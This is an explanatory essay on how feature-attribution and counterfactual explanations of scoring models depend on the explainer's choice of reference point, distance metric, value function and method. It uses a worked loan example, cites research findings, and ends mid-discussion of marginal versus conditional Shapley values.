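# Why explanations that highlight a few features depend on the explainer's choices: reference points, distance metrics and methods

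## How an explanation singles out a few features

Lenders, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to score people and to help decide what happens to them. Such a model takes in a list of inputs, called features, such as an applicant's income, and returns a number. In machine learning, training on past cases produces the rule that turns the features into the number, and this rule can involve millions of internal quantities. Someone who asks why they were turned down could do little with the whole rule, even if the company disclosed it. The usual answer names only a few features.

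In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) define a feature-highlighting explanation as one that points a person to the specific features in the model "that matter to the individual decision", where each type may define "matter" differently. They discuss two types and allow that there could be others.

Two types of explanation single out a few features. The first, the counterfactual explanation, states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Such explanations aim at recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a different decision next time.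 The second type is the principal reason, a factor that US credit law requires a lender to name when it refuses an application. Principal reasons tend to be vaguer ("length of employment") and serve more to justify the decision than to advise the applicant.

Feature attribution is a third type. It gives every feature a number for how much it contributed to one output of the model. The full list of numbers doesn't single out any features, but people seldom use all of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that users typically read attributions as a ranking of the features that mattered most. An attribution fits the definition when someone reads only the top of that ranking.

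### A loan with two features

Take a lender that scores applicants by this rule:

score = 2 × income (in $10,000s) + 4 × years in current job

The pass mark is 30. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has 3 years in the job gets 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 20 points, so the lender refuses the loan. Barocas and colleagues use the same two features in one of their figures, but the weights and pass mark here are only for illustration.

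Even though this model is fully visible, the answer to "which feature was to blame?" depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the applicant knows two people who got the loan. Ann earns $80,000 and has 4 years in her job, which makes 32 points. Ben earns $50,000 and has 6 years in his, which makes 34. The applicant is 12 points behind Ann, mostly because of income (8 points), and 14 points behind Ben, mostly because of years in the job (12 points). Both explanations are correct. Ann and Ben each serve as a reference point, the input or group that an explainer compares a case with. Many papers call it a baseline.

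The weights alone don't show which feature to blame, because they depend on the units. A year counts for 4 points and $10,000 of income for only 2, but if the lender recorded income in $100,000s, the weight on income would be 20 and nobody's score would change. Counting the points that each feature brought in, 8 from income and 12 from the job, doesn't avoid a comparison either. Blaming income because it brought in less compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing and has just started work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations, makes the general point that data in tables rarely contain a neutral reference point.

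Counterfactuals have the same difficulty. The applicant needs 10 more points, which could come from an extra $50,000 of income, 2.5 more years in the job, or $30,000 and one more year together. To report the smallest of these changes, the lender needs a distance metric, the rule for measuring how large a change to the input is. The scoring formula doesn't determine how many dollars of income count as the same size of change as one year in the job.

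Philosophers and psychologists found this structure in everyday explanation long before anyone applied it to models. Miller (2017) reviews that work in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that people who ask why something happened are asking "why P rather than Q?", often without stating Q. In his example, a woman named Elizabeth opens a door because she feels hot. This is a good explanation of why she didn't leave the door shut, but a poor one of why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because the heat would account for that just as well. The refused applicant may likewise want to know why the lender refused rather than approved, which a counterfactual answers, or why it refused this applicant and approved Ann, which calls for an attribution with Ann as the reference point.

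According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no hidden contrast but ask for a plain fact, and that the proper answer to these is an unbroken causal story. In the loan example, the lender could give the formula and the sum that came to 20, and that would explain the refusal without bringing in Ann or Ben. A comparison becomes necessary when somebody wants to cut the answer down to one feature.

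### The Shapley value

The shares in the Ann and Ben comparisons were easy to read off because the score is a plain sum. In most machine-learning models the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. The shares then depend on the order in which one swaps the reference values for the applicant's own. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players; here the features are the players and the model's output is what they divide. For feature i,

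φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set.

- φᵢ is the share that goes to feature i, d is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S.
- v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S count as present. The name for v is the value function. To calculate it, someone has to say what happens to the absent features.
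- The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins the features already in S.
- The first bracket is a weight. The d features can line up in d! orders, and in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of these exactly the members of S stand ahead of i. The weight is therefore the probability that i finds precisely S in place when the order is random.

Put together, the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features could be added.

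With Ann as the reference point, an absent feature takes Ann's value. With both features absent, the score is Ann's own, 32. The score is 24 with only the applicant's income, 28 with only the applicant's years in the job, and 20 with both. Income lowers the score by 8 whether it is added first (32 to 24) or second (28 to 20), so its Shapley value is −8. The same steps give −4 for years in the job. The two values add up to −12, the whole gap between the applicant's score and Ann's.

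The order in which features are changed from their reference values to their actual values doesn't affect their contributions in a sum, but it can in a product. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the model x₁ × x₂ and the case (1, 1). From the reference point (0, 0), the first feature changed adds nothing and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature one half. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead, x₁ gets 0 because it already equals its reference value, and x₂ gets 1, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

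Shapley values owe much of their standing to a theorem, which shows that they are the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and adding two games together adds their shares. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the theorem applies only once the game v has been chosen. Researchers have built v in several ways and obtained very different Shapley values for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi say that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given v, but it doesn't help anyone choose v.

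SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's features. An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, 4 sets for the loan and more than a million for a model with 20 features, so the general-purpose versions use only a sample of the sets. They also tend to replace a single reference point such as Ann with a sample of cases, called background data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that when absent features take their values from such background data, the result is the average of the attributions against each case in it.

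Integrated Gradients, the other attribution method that comes up often, adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the reference point to the case. Writing x for the case, r for the reference point and f for the model,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The gradient is how fast the output changes as feature i changes, and α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the case. The gradients of the loan score are 2 and 4 everywhere, so with Ann as the reference point the method gives 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 for income and 4 × (3 − 4) = −4 for years in the job, the same as before. On more complex models, the two methods can give different results. Integrated Gradients also needs a model with gradients, which rules out the tree-based models common in lending.

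### What "subjective" means here

Barocas and colleagues write that these explanations are "far more complex and subjective than they appear". Here, an explanation is subjective if it is choice-dependent, meaning that it changes with a decision the model and the data leave to the explainer, such as the choice of Ann over Ben. Once the explainer has chosen, the rest is arithmetic that anyone can check. For example, the claim "Compared with Ben, income accounts for most of the gap" is false regardless of who believes it.

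Some choices can still be better than others. The philosopher David Lewis roughly denied this about ordinary causal talk, in which people pick out one of an event's many causes as "the" cause. He had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward (2026) argues against him in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, drawing on experiments in psychology. When lightning strikes dry leaves and a fire starts, the fire needed both, but people name the lightning, which is the rarer of the two. Such selections follow regular patterns, and Woodward thinks these often serve a purpose, such as identifying the best factor to intervene on. He also grants that people's selections do not always fit the purposes they seem to have.

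The experiments support the claim that a selection can be better or worse for a given aim. But they concern people judging simple everyday stories, so they are not evidence that the output of a lender's software serves any of the applicant's purposes. Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that awards a B+. A student who wants to know what was missing learns more from a comparison with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, than from a comparison with the entire class.

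### Choice and chance

Explanations also differ by chance when software randomly samples the people it compares an applicant with. Suppose half of the people whom the lender accepted are like Ann and half are like Ben, and the lender wants to compare the applicant with all of them. The average attribution is −5 for income and −8 for years in the job, so the explanation should name years in the job. But if the software draws just one accepted person at random as its background data, it will name income in half of all runs. With ten random draws, it will still do so in about one run in eighteen, and with a hundred, in fewer than one in ten thousand. A larger sample reduces this sampling error but doesn't show whether accepted applicants were the right group to compare with.

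The errors can be large in practice. Merrick and Taly used 100 reference cases to explain one prediction of a model of hourly bicycle rentals. They got −10 for the hour of the day, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. They recommend first formulating the question, which fixes the reference group, and only then approximating the answer and reporting the uncertainty.

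Retraining is a second source of chance because training usually involves random numbers. The same data and procedure can yield models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. Adding reference cases doesn't reduce this variation; one has to retrain several times and see which explanations persist. To separate chance from choice, Hwang and colleagues hold fixed the dataset, task, class of model, explanation method and case, and count as chance whatever still varies from run to run. They treat a change of background distribution as a change in the quantity being estimated, which makes it a choice. Researchers can deal with chance by computing more and reporting a margin of error, but they need to state and defend their choices.

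### The choices, in order

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they sort the methods by five mathematical choices that each one makes, openly or not. Counterfactuals and principal reasons bring in others. Roughly in the order in which they come up for someone who builds an explanation, the main ones are these:

1. **The form.** Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between a counterfactual and a principal reason, and observe that people rarely notice they are choosing.
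2. **The comparison.** An attribution needs a reference point or background data. A counterfactual needs a target, which may be approval as such or approval at a certain interest rate.
3. **The missing features** (for Shapley values). Ann's values stood in for the applicant's above, but if people with long careers also tend to earn more, one could instead fill in the income that is typical for someone with 3 years in the job.
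4. **The method** (attribution only), which may be a Shapley value, Integrated Gradients or one of many others.
5. **The distance metric** (mainly counterfactuals). A common one divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a feature's values from their median, to put features on one scale. For incomes of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $110,000 the median is $50,000 and the MAD is $20,000, so a raise of $50,000 counts as 2.5.
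6. **What to show.** Somebody has to decide how many features to name, and which counterfactual to report when several would have changed the decision.

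## The reference point in feature attribution

A feature attribution splits up the difference between two outputs of a model, one for the case and one for the reference point. To see why, start from the reference point and change its features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each change moves the score by some amount, and together the amounts have to cover the whole distance from the reference score to the applicant's score. This is true in every order, so it is also true of the Shapley value, which averages over the orders. Integrated Gradients covers the same distance by changing all the features at once in tiny steps. Writing f for the model, x for the case, r for the reference point and φᵢ for the contribution of feature i, both methods satisfy

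φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(r)

The model and the applicant determine f(x), but the explainer chooses r. A different r can change the total on the right, or change only the shares on the left.

When the score is a weighted sum, each share is easy to calculate:

contribution of a feature = its weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

### One refusal, three reference points

The applicant from the loan example earns $40,000, has 3 years in the job and scores 20 points, 10 short of the pass mark. Suppose the average applicant earns $70,000 and has 4 years in the job. Compared with that average, income contributes 2 × (4 − 7) = −6 and years in the job 4 × (3 − 4) = −4. Suppose applicants who only just passed earn on average $50,000 and have 5 years in the job. Compared with them, income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and years in the job 4 × (3 − 5) = −8.

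| Reference point | Its score | Income | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant ($70,000, 4 years) | 30 | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| Applicants who just passed ($50,000, 5 years) | 30 | −2 | −8 | −10 |
| Zero ($0, 0 years) | 0 | +8 | +12 | +20 |

The main reason switches from income to years in the job when the reference point changes from the average applicant to those who just passed, although the formula, the applicant and the shortfall of 10 points stay the same. One year in the job is worth as many points as $20,000 of income, so income is the main reason whenever the reference person's lead in income, divided by $20,000, is larger than their lead in years. The average applicant earns $30,000 more than this applicant and has one more year in the job. Those who just passed earn only $10,000 more but have two more years in the job.

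Under the official commentary on the federal rule about refusals, US lenders may use either comparison to find their reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore follow the commentary and still give the same person different main reasons.

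With a reference point of zero, both features count in the applicant's favour, because the applicant has more income and more experience than someone who has neither. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the lender refused the application.

### What each kind of reference point misses

Zero is nevertheless a common choice. With zero or any other single input as the reference point, a feature gets no credit when its value equals the reference value, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference point is all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though such a level would be fatal.

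The inventors of Integrated Gradients suggested a black image as the natural reference point for object recognition. Black pixels then get no credit, even when they make up much of the object, as in a picture of a killer whale. Any single-colour reference image has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. In tables, zero may not stand for absence. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) mentions features that record a category as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is just one of the categories.

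Sturmfels and his co-authors discuss several ways around this, each with its own weakness. One is to use the image farthest from the original, so that no pixel matches. That image still carries a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas get little credit and edges get a lot. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will match the original by chance. Averaging over many noise images removes the effect of chance, though the explainer must still choose which distribution the noise comes from.

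Using real cases as background data avoids made-up inputs, at least as starting points. What it misses is whatever most of the background cases have in common. Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company whose model recommends an applicant only if he is a man and also a good lifter. Of the people who apply, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters, all of them men. The model's output is 1 for a man who lifts well and 0.5 on average over all applicants, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features. Now fill in the absent features from randomly drawn applicants:

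- With only his sex present, the expected output is 0.5, because half of the applicants lift well.
- With only his lifting present, it is 0.9, because nine in ten are men.
- Being a man therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.05. Lifting adds 0.4 or 0.5, an average of 0.45.

The model needs both features equally, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex. If the background data instead contain every combination of the two features equally often, each feature gets 0.375. A company that excludes women could therefore produce explanations in which sex gets little credit, simply because few women apply.

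Another option is to put the reference point exactly on the pass mark. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) argue that if people act on whether an output is above or below some value, then an input that produces exactly that value is neutral. They also note that there are usually infinitely many such inputs. In the loan example, the average applicant and those who just passed both score exactly 30, so both are neutral, but the main reason depends on which one is used as the reference point. A person with an income of $110,000 and 2 years in the job also scores 30, as does someone with $30,000 and 6 years. Against the first, income contributes −14 and years in the job +4. Against the second, income contributes +2 and years in the job −12.

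To narrow the choice, Izzo and his co-authors require the reference point to be at the same percentile of every feature, or at the mirror-image percentile for features that lower the output as they increase. For the simplest networks, this can determine a single input. Deeper networks need a set of reference points, and the computation required to find them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The percentile rule seems reasonable, but it's an extra assumption about fairness between features that doesn't follow from the pass mark or the model.

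A lender can also compare the applicant with the nearest case that it would approve. Counterfactual SHAP, a variant of SHAP, does this with several cases at once by using counterfactuals of the applicant as the background data. The attribution then depends heavily on which cases the search finds. If the search returns a person with $90,000 and the same 3 years in the job, income gets all of the −10. If it returns one with the same income and 5.5 years, time in the job gets all of it. A feature that the search leaves unchanged gets nothing, however much it lowered the applicant's score. Which case is nearest depends on the distance metric.

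### Zero after a shift of the data

A reference point of zero also depends on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose the lender starts to store income as the amount above or below $50,000. To keep everyone's score the same, it adds 10 points to the formula:

score = 2 × (stored income, in $10,000s) + 4 × years in current job + 10

The applicant's stored income is now −1, and the score is −2 + 12 + 10 = 20, as before. But comparing the applicant with zero now means comparing them with someone who earns $50,000 and has just started work, so income contributes −2 instead of +8.

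Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the same to neural networks. Each unit in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If someone adds a fixed shift m to every input, replacing b with b − w·m cancels it:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Kindermans and his co-authors trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made a matching network for the same images with pixel values from −1 to 0. The later layers receive the same numbers in both networks, so the two give the same output for every image. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

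Explanations that used only the gradients were identical for the two networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a simple attribution method, gave different explanations. So did Integrated Gradients with a reference point of zeros, because 0 means black for the first network and white for the second. When the reference point was instead the darkest pixel value in the data, Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation for both.

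They then found shifts for which this definition also fails. Adding a chequered pattern to every image made the pattern appear in the attributions. They could also choose which picture appeared. Gradient times input equals a desired picture s if the shifted input equals s divided by the gradient, so they calculated the shift that would achieve this for a drawing of a cat. They limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanation of a digit with both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although the shift did not affect the network's predictions.

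For Integrated Gradients, most of the problem comes from the reference point, although the paper's title blames the methods. If the reference point receives the same shift as the data, then (x + m) − (r + m) = x − r, and the attributions don't change for any m. They change only when the explainer keeps using zero, or a plain black image, as the reference point after its meaning has changed. A lender can avoid this by defining the reference point as "a person with $50,000 and 5 years in the job" and converting it along with the rest of the data. Still, the experiment shows how easily someone could manipulate an explanation without changing any of the model's decisions. A person can spot a cat among digits, but Kindermans and his co-authors doubt that anyone would catch the same trick in a model of sound or language, and a table of loan applications seems no easier to inspect by eye.

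### Measurements of the effect

Several groups have tried to find out which reference points work best. In most of their tests, they remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the model's output drops. They treat a larger drop as evidence of a better attribution.

Sturmfels and his co-authors did this with 1,000 images that an image classifier had labelled correctly, but they don't name a best reference point. Training images and uniform random noise did better than most other reference points. The blurred image did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. Every such test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and it may favour the reference point that uses the same replacement. When the researchers removed a whole box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the reference points did about equally well, and only slightly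 better than random noise used in place of an attribution.

Haug and his co-authors ran the test on tabular data, which is closer to what lenders use. Their five data sets had between 1,993 and 50,000 rows and included one on credit card fraud and one on defendants' risk of reoffending. They combined four attribution methods with six kinds of reference point, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise, and recorded how much the F1 score, a measure of how well a model classifies, fell.

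A constant, a blurred copy, a slightly noisy copy and the average of a training sample all tended to do well. The farthest case and random values from each feature's full range often did little better than chance. Random values had been among the best choices for images, but Haug and colleagues suspect that in tables they produce people who don't resemble anyone in the data. No reference point was best in every test, and on the fraud data the choice made no difference. The study is good evidence that some reference points are poor choices for tables. It is weaker evidence about the refused applicant's problem, because an F1 score averages over many cases, and two reference points can do equally well on average while highlighting different features for the same person.

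Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, tested nine reference points on three kinds of medical image. One kind, manometry, records pressure in the oesophagus, where disease can show up as missing pressure. A reference point of zeros can match the very pattern that a doctor is looking for, which then gets no credit. The group therefore used generative models to produce a healthy version of each patient's image and took this as the reference point. They measured what share of the attribution fell outside the region annotated as diseased. The results for seven of the reference points, with the same classifier and with Integrated Gradients or its average over several reference images, were as follows:

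| Reference point | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones (white) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, first generator | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version, second generator | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The best reference point for each kind of image was a healthy version of that image. Both generators' versions did much better than the other reference points on manometry, but only slightly better than plain black on brain scans. Compared with the blurred image on X-rays, the second generator's version did slightly better and the first generator's did slightly worse. Black also beat the average of real healthy brain scans, which left 83% of the attribution outside the annotated region. If that region is where the attribution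 should be, even the best reference points put most of it in the wrong place.

A healthy reference image gives attributions that fit medical expectations better, but it remains open whether they describe the classifier better. The measure used is agreement with the annotation, and the classifier could be using something else in the image. Geiger and colleagues tested this by taking an attribution and deleting everything outside the annotated region. If the classifier relied on that region, removing pixels in the order given by the trimmed map should have made its confidence drop quickly, but it didn't on any of the three data sets. The classifier may use information from elsewhere, or images with missing pixels may be so unusual that its output for them means little. The researchers couldn't tell which.

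Knowing the right answer in advance would make attributions easier to judge. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, came close to this by using the Lorenz-63 model of chaotic motion, which has three variables and known equations. They trained a network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. They then used the equations alone to calculate what an attribution for the true system would look like, once for methods of the gradient-times-input type, which implicitly compare with zero, and once for Integrated Gradients with the average state as the reference point.

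At 500 sampled states, the sizes of the network's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation of the matching type, except for one method that fitted less well. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the calculation of the other type. The directions agreed better, in 90 to 100% of cases with the matching type and 65 to 76% with the other. So both kinds of attribution can be right about the same forecast and still have little in common. It is unclear how much of this is due to the reference point, because the two types also use different formulas.

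### Reference points for credit refusals

Lending has no equivalent of the black image as a default reference point. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on applications for home equity credit and explained the same applicants repeatedly with different reference points. They report that the reference point can affect an explanation as much as the applicant's own profile does. The explanations varied less when the researchers allowed only reference points on the threshold between acceptance and refusal. Typical deviations fell from 0.002 to 0.001, though both figures are heavily rounded.

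They also looked at three people a lender might naturally compare an applicant with. A borderline applicant is neutral for the model, but that profile has no special meaning in lending. The average applicant is easy to understand, but the model's risk estimate for this person was 59%, above the threshold for refusal. Its estimate for someone with no credit history was 100%, so almost any refused applicant would look good on balance next to that person, as in the comparison with zero in the loan example.

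Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work at the bank Wells Fargo and propose a method for explaining refusals. They pick a reference point among the inputs that the lender would accept and divide up the difference with the Shapley value. For the reference point itself they discuss three options:

- **High values of every feature.** They describe values at or near the maximum as common practice, and think that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable.
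- **The nearest point on the threshold.** This is the most favourable one for the applicant, because it involves the smallest changes. However, the threshold is itself an estimate, and a reference point that differs from one applicant to the next is hard to explain to many customers.
- **The nearest point that differs only in some features**, namely those that the applicant can change more easily.

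They don't choose between these, and write that any reference point will work for their methodology. The arithmetic does work with any of them, but their own example shows why the choice still matters to the applicant. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features and refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. Their reference point was the 75th percentile of each feature, a profile with a probability of only 1.6%. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account made up 59.5% of the difference, and the number of recent credit inquiries 31.2%.

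The method works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. The applicant's log-odds were −0.88, the approval threshold was −1.10 and the reference point was −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the attribution divides up the 3.24 between the applicant and the reference point. Recent inquiries alone contributed 1.01, so by these figures an applicant with no recent inquiries would easily have been approved, even with the same short credit history. Credit age is the main reason this applicant is not an exceptionally safe customer, but not necessarily the main reason for the refusal.

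### The reply that each reference point poses its own question

Merrick and Taly answer much of this by treating an attribution as a contrastive explanation, one that explains why the model gave one output rather than another. The reference point determines the output used for comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also connects Shapley values with Miller's findings about contrast. If this view is right, −6 and −4 explain why the applicant scored below the average applicant, −2 and −8 explain why the applicant scored below those who just passed, and the two pairs don't conflict. An attribution is then relative to its reference point, as a distance is relative to a starting point, but it isn't arbitrary.

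Higgs and colleagues describe how Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the mean global temperature from a map of that year's temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 using three reference points. With 0°C as the reference, the attributions covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics, which fits what physicists know about sunlight and the greenhouse effect. With the average of 1850 to 1880, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, the regions that made 2022 warmer than pre-industrial times. With the year 2025, they were small everywhere, since the difference to explain was only 0.3°C. These maps don't contradict each other, because each explains the difference from a different reference point.

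The reply refutes the charge that anything goes, because once the explainer has named the reference point, the rest is arithmetic. But this defence applies only to explanations that meet certain conditions, and many don't.

An explanation has to name its reference point. "Your income was too low" doesn't tell the applicant which comparison it is based on. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out the same gap in explanations of image classifiers. A picture that highlights fur texture may explain why a classifier chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but is irrelevant to why it chose "dog" rather than "cat". People who aren't told which contrast the picture explains may misread it.

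The contrast should also be one that somebody could care about, but some reference points are used only because the formula requires a value. No doctor needs to know why a patient's risk differs from that of a patient with no blood sugar, and the Lorenz-63 system never visits the state in which all three variables are zero.

Background data cause a subtler problem, because an average over many comparisons may not describe any of them. If an applicant earns $60,000, and half of the people in the background data earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000, income might contribute +4 against the first half and −4 against the second, which averages to 0. Income then looks irrelevant, even though it made a difference in every comparison. An explainer can fix this by reporting the two halves separately, but has to choose to check for differences that the average hides.

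The most serious problem is that ordinary questions are too vague to determine a reference point. An applicant might ask, "Why did they turn me down when other people got the loan?" This question is contrastive, but "other people" could mean Ann, Ben, the average of everyone who got the loan or the average of those who just passed. The answer is income if the applicant is compared with Ann, but years in the job if the comparison is with Ben. So even an explainer who sincerely wants to answer the question has to make it more precise first, and that choice may determine which feature ranks highest.

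### Who picks the question

In practice, the lender, or whoever set the defaults in its software, usually chooses the reference point. The lender can also see the explanations that different reference points produce before choosing one. If it would rather tell applicants about their years in the job than about their income, it can compare them with people who barely passed. The moving company in Merrick and Taly's example would benefit from comparing applicants with all applicants, and neither it nor the lender would have to state anything false.

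Elisha and colleagues think that the user's question should determine the contrast, and Modarres and colleagues propose studying which reference points credit applicants understand and trust. Letting applicants choose the reference point would take the decision away from the party with something to hide, but two people with identical applications could then receive different main reasons because they asked different questions. No single reference point serves every purpose. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next time is better off with a nearby approved case, one who suspects unfair treatment needs a comparison with similar people whom the lender approved, and an auditor who wants to compare a thousand refusals needs the same reference point in all of them.

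As a modest safeguard, the lender could choose its reference point before it sees any applications, name it in every explanation, and check whether the main reason stays the same under the other comparison. For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and 3 years in the job, the main reason changes, so the lender could report both features. For an applicant with $70,000 and 1 year, years in the job is the main reason under both comparisons. Income contributes 0 and years in the job −12 against the average applicant, and +4 and −16 against those who just passed.

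## How the missing features are filled in

A model can't run on an incomplete application, so to calculate a Shapley value, an explainer has to fill in values for the absent features. The earlier example used Ann's values, but an explainer that uses background data must also choose which applicants to draw from. If the applicant's income of $40,000 is present and their years in the job are absent, the explainer can draw the years from all applicants, or only from those who also earn $40,000.

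Drawing from everyone gives the marginal value function, and drawing only from those who match gives the conditional one. Write x_S for the applicant's own values of the features in S, X for a randomly drawn person from the background data, X_R for that person's values of the remaining features, and E for the average over such draws:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

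The bar means "given that", so the conditional average covers only people who match the applicant on every feature in S. Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the set of inputs that could really occur. The two functions are equal when the features are independent. Otherwise, as Sarpong and Commey note, they lead to different Shapley values.

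In the loan example, the average applicant earns $70,000 and has 4 years in the job, and the marginal function gives −6 for income and −4 for years. If applicants who earn $40,000 average 3.5 years in the job, and applicants with 3 years average $45,000, the conditional function gives a score of 8 + 14 = 22 with only income present and 9 + 12 = 21 with only years present. Income lowers the score by 8 if it comes first (30 to 22) and by 1 if it comes second (21 to 20), an average of −4.5. The same calculation gives −5.5 for years in the job. The main reason switches from income to years in the job, although the formula, the applicant and the background data are the same.

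An explainer can also draw each absent feature separately, so the filled-in values may not even fit with each other. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* says this worsens the problem of impossible inputs, yet the analysts in that audit rated it the clearest version. Drawing features separately can also change the total to be explained. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x₁ × x₂, with data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5 over real cases but 0.25 when the explainer draws the features separately.

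### A feature that the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which the two functions clearly come apart. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For a case in which both are 1, the value functions are:

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
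|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional functions differ only when x₂ alone is present. The marginal function still draws x₁ from everyone, which gives 0.5. The conditional function draws x₁ only from people whose x₂ is 1, and all of them also have an x₁ of 1.

Under the marginal function, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.25, 0.25), and x₂ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

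This is consistent with Shapley's theorem. The theorem gives nothing to a feature that never changes the value of the game v, but x₂ changes the conditional v from 0.5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the conditions so that they apply to the model itself. They add that a feature's units and zero point shouldn't affect its attribution, and that raising a feature shouldn't lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as the feature rises. For a given reference point, the Shapley value with missing features filled in from that point is the only method that meets all these conditions. Replacing the last condition with one about proportional shares leaves Integrated Gradients as the only method.

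### The causal case for the marginal function

Janzing and his co-authors distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. A long career may raise a person's income, but the model's inputs affect only the output, not each other. To find the effect of one input, one sets it to a value and leaves the others with their usual distribution. The average output after this intervention equals the marginal v. The conditional v also includes the effects of other inputs that tend to go along with the one that is present.

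This argument doesn't require a theory of how income and careers are related in the world, which makes it attractive to lenders and auditors. But it assumes that the person who asks for the explanation wants to know about the software.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional function but used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal function was the right choice all along, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve the approximation. Researchers still disagree about which function is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal form as the most common. Both cite Lundberg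 and Lee.

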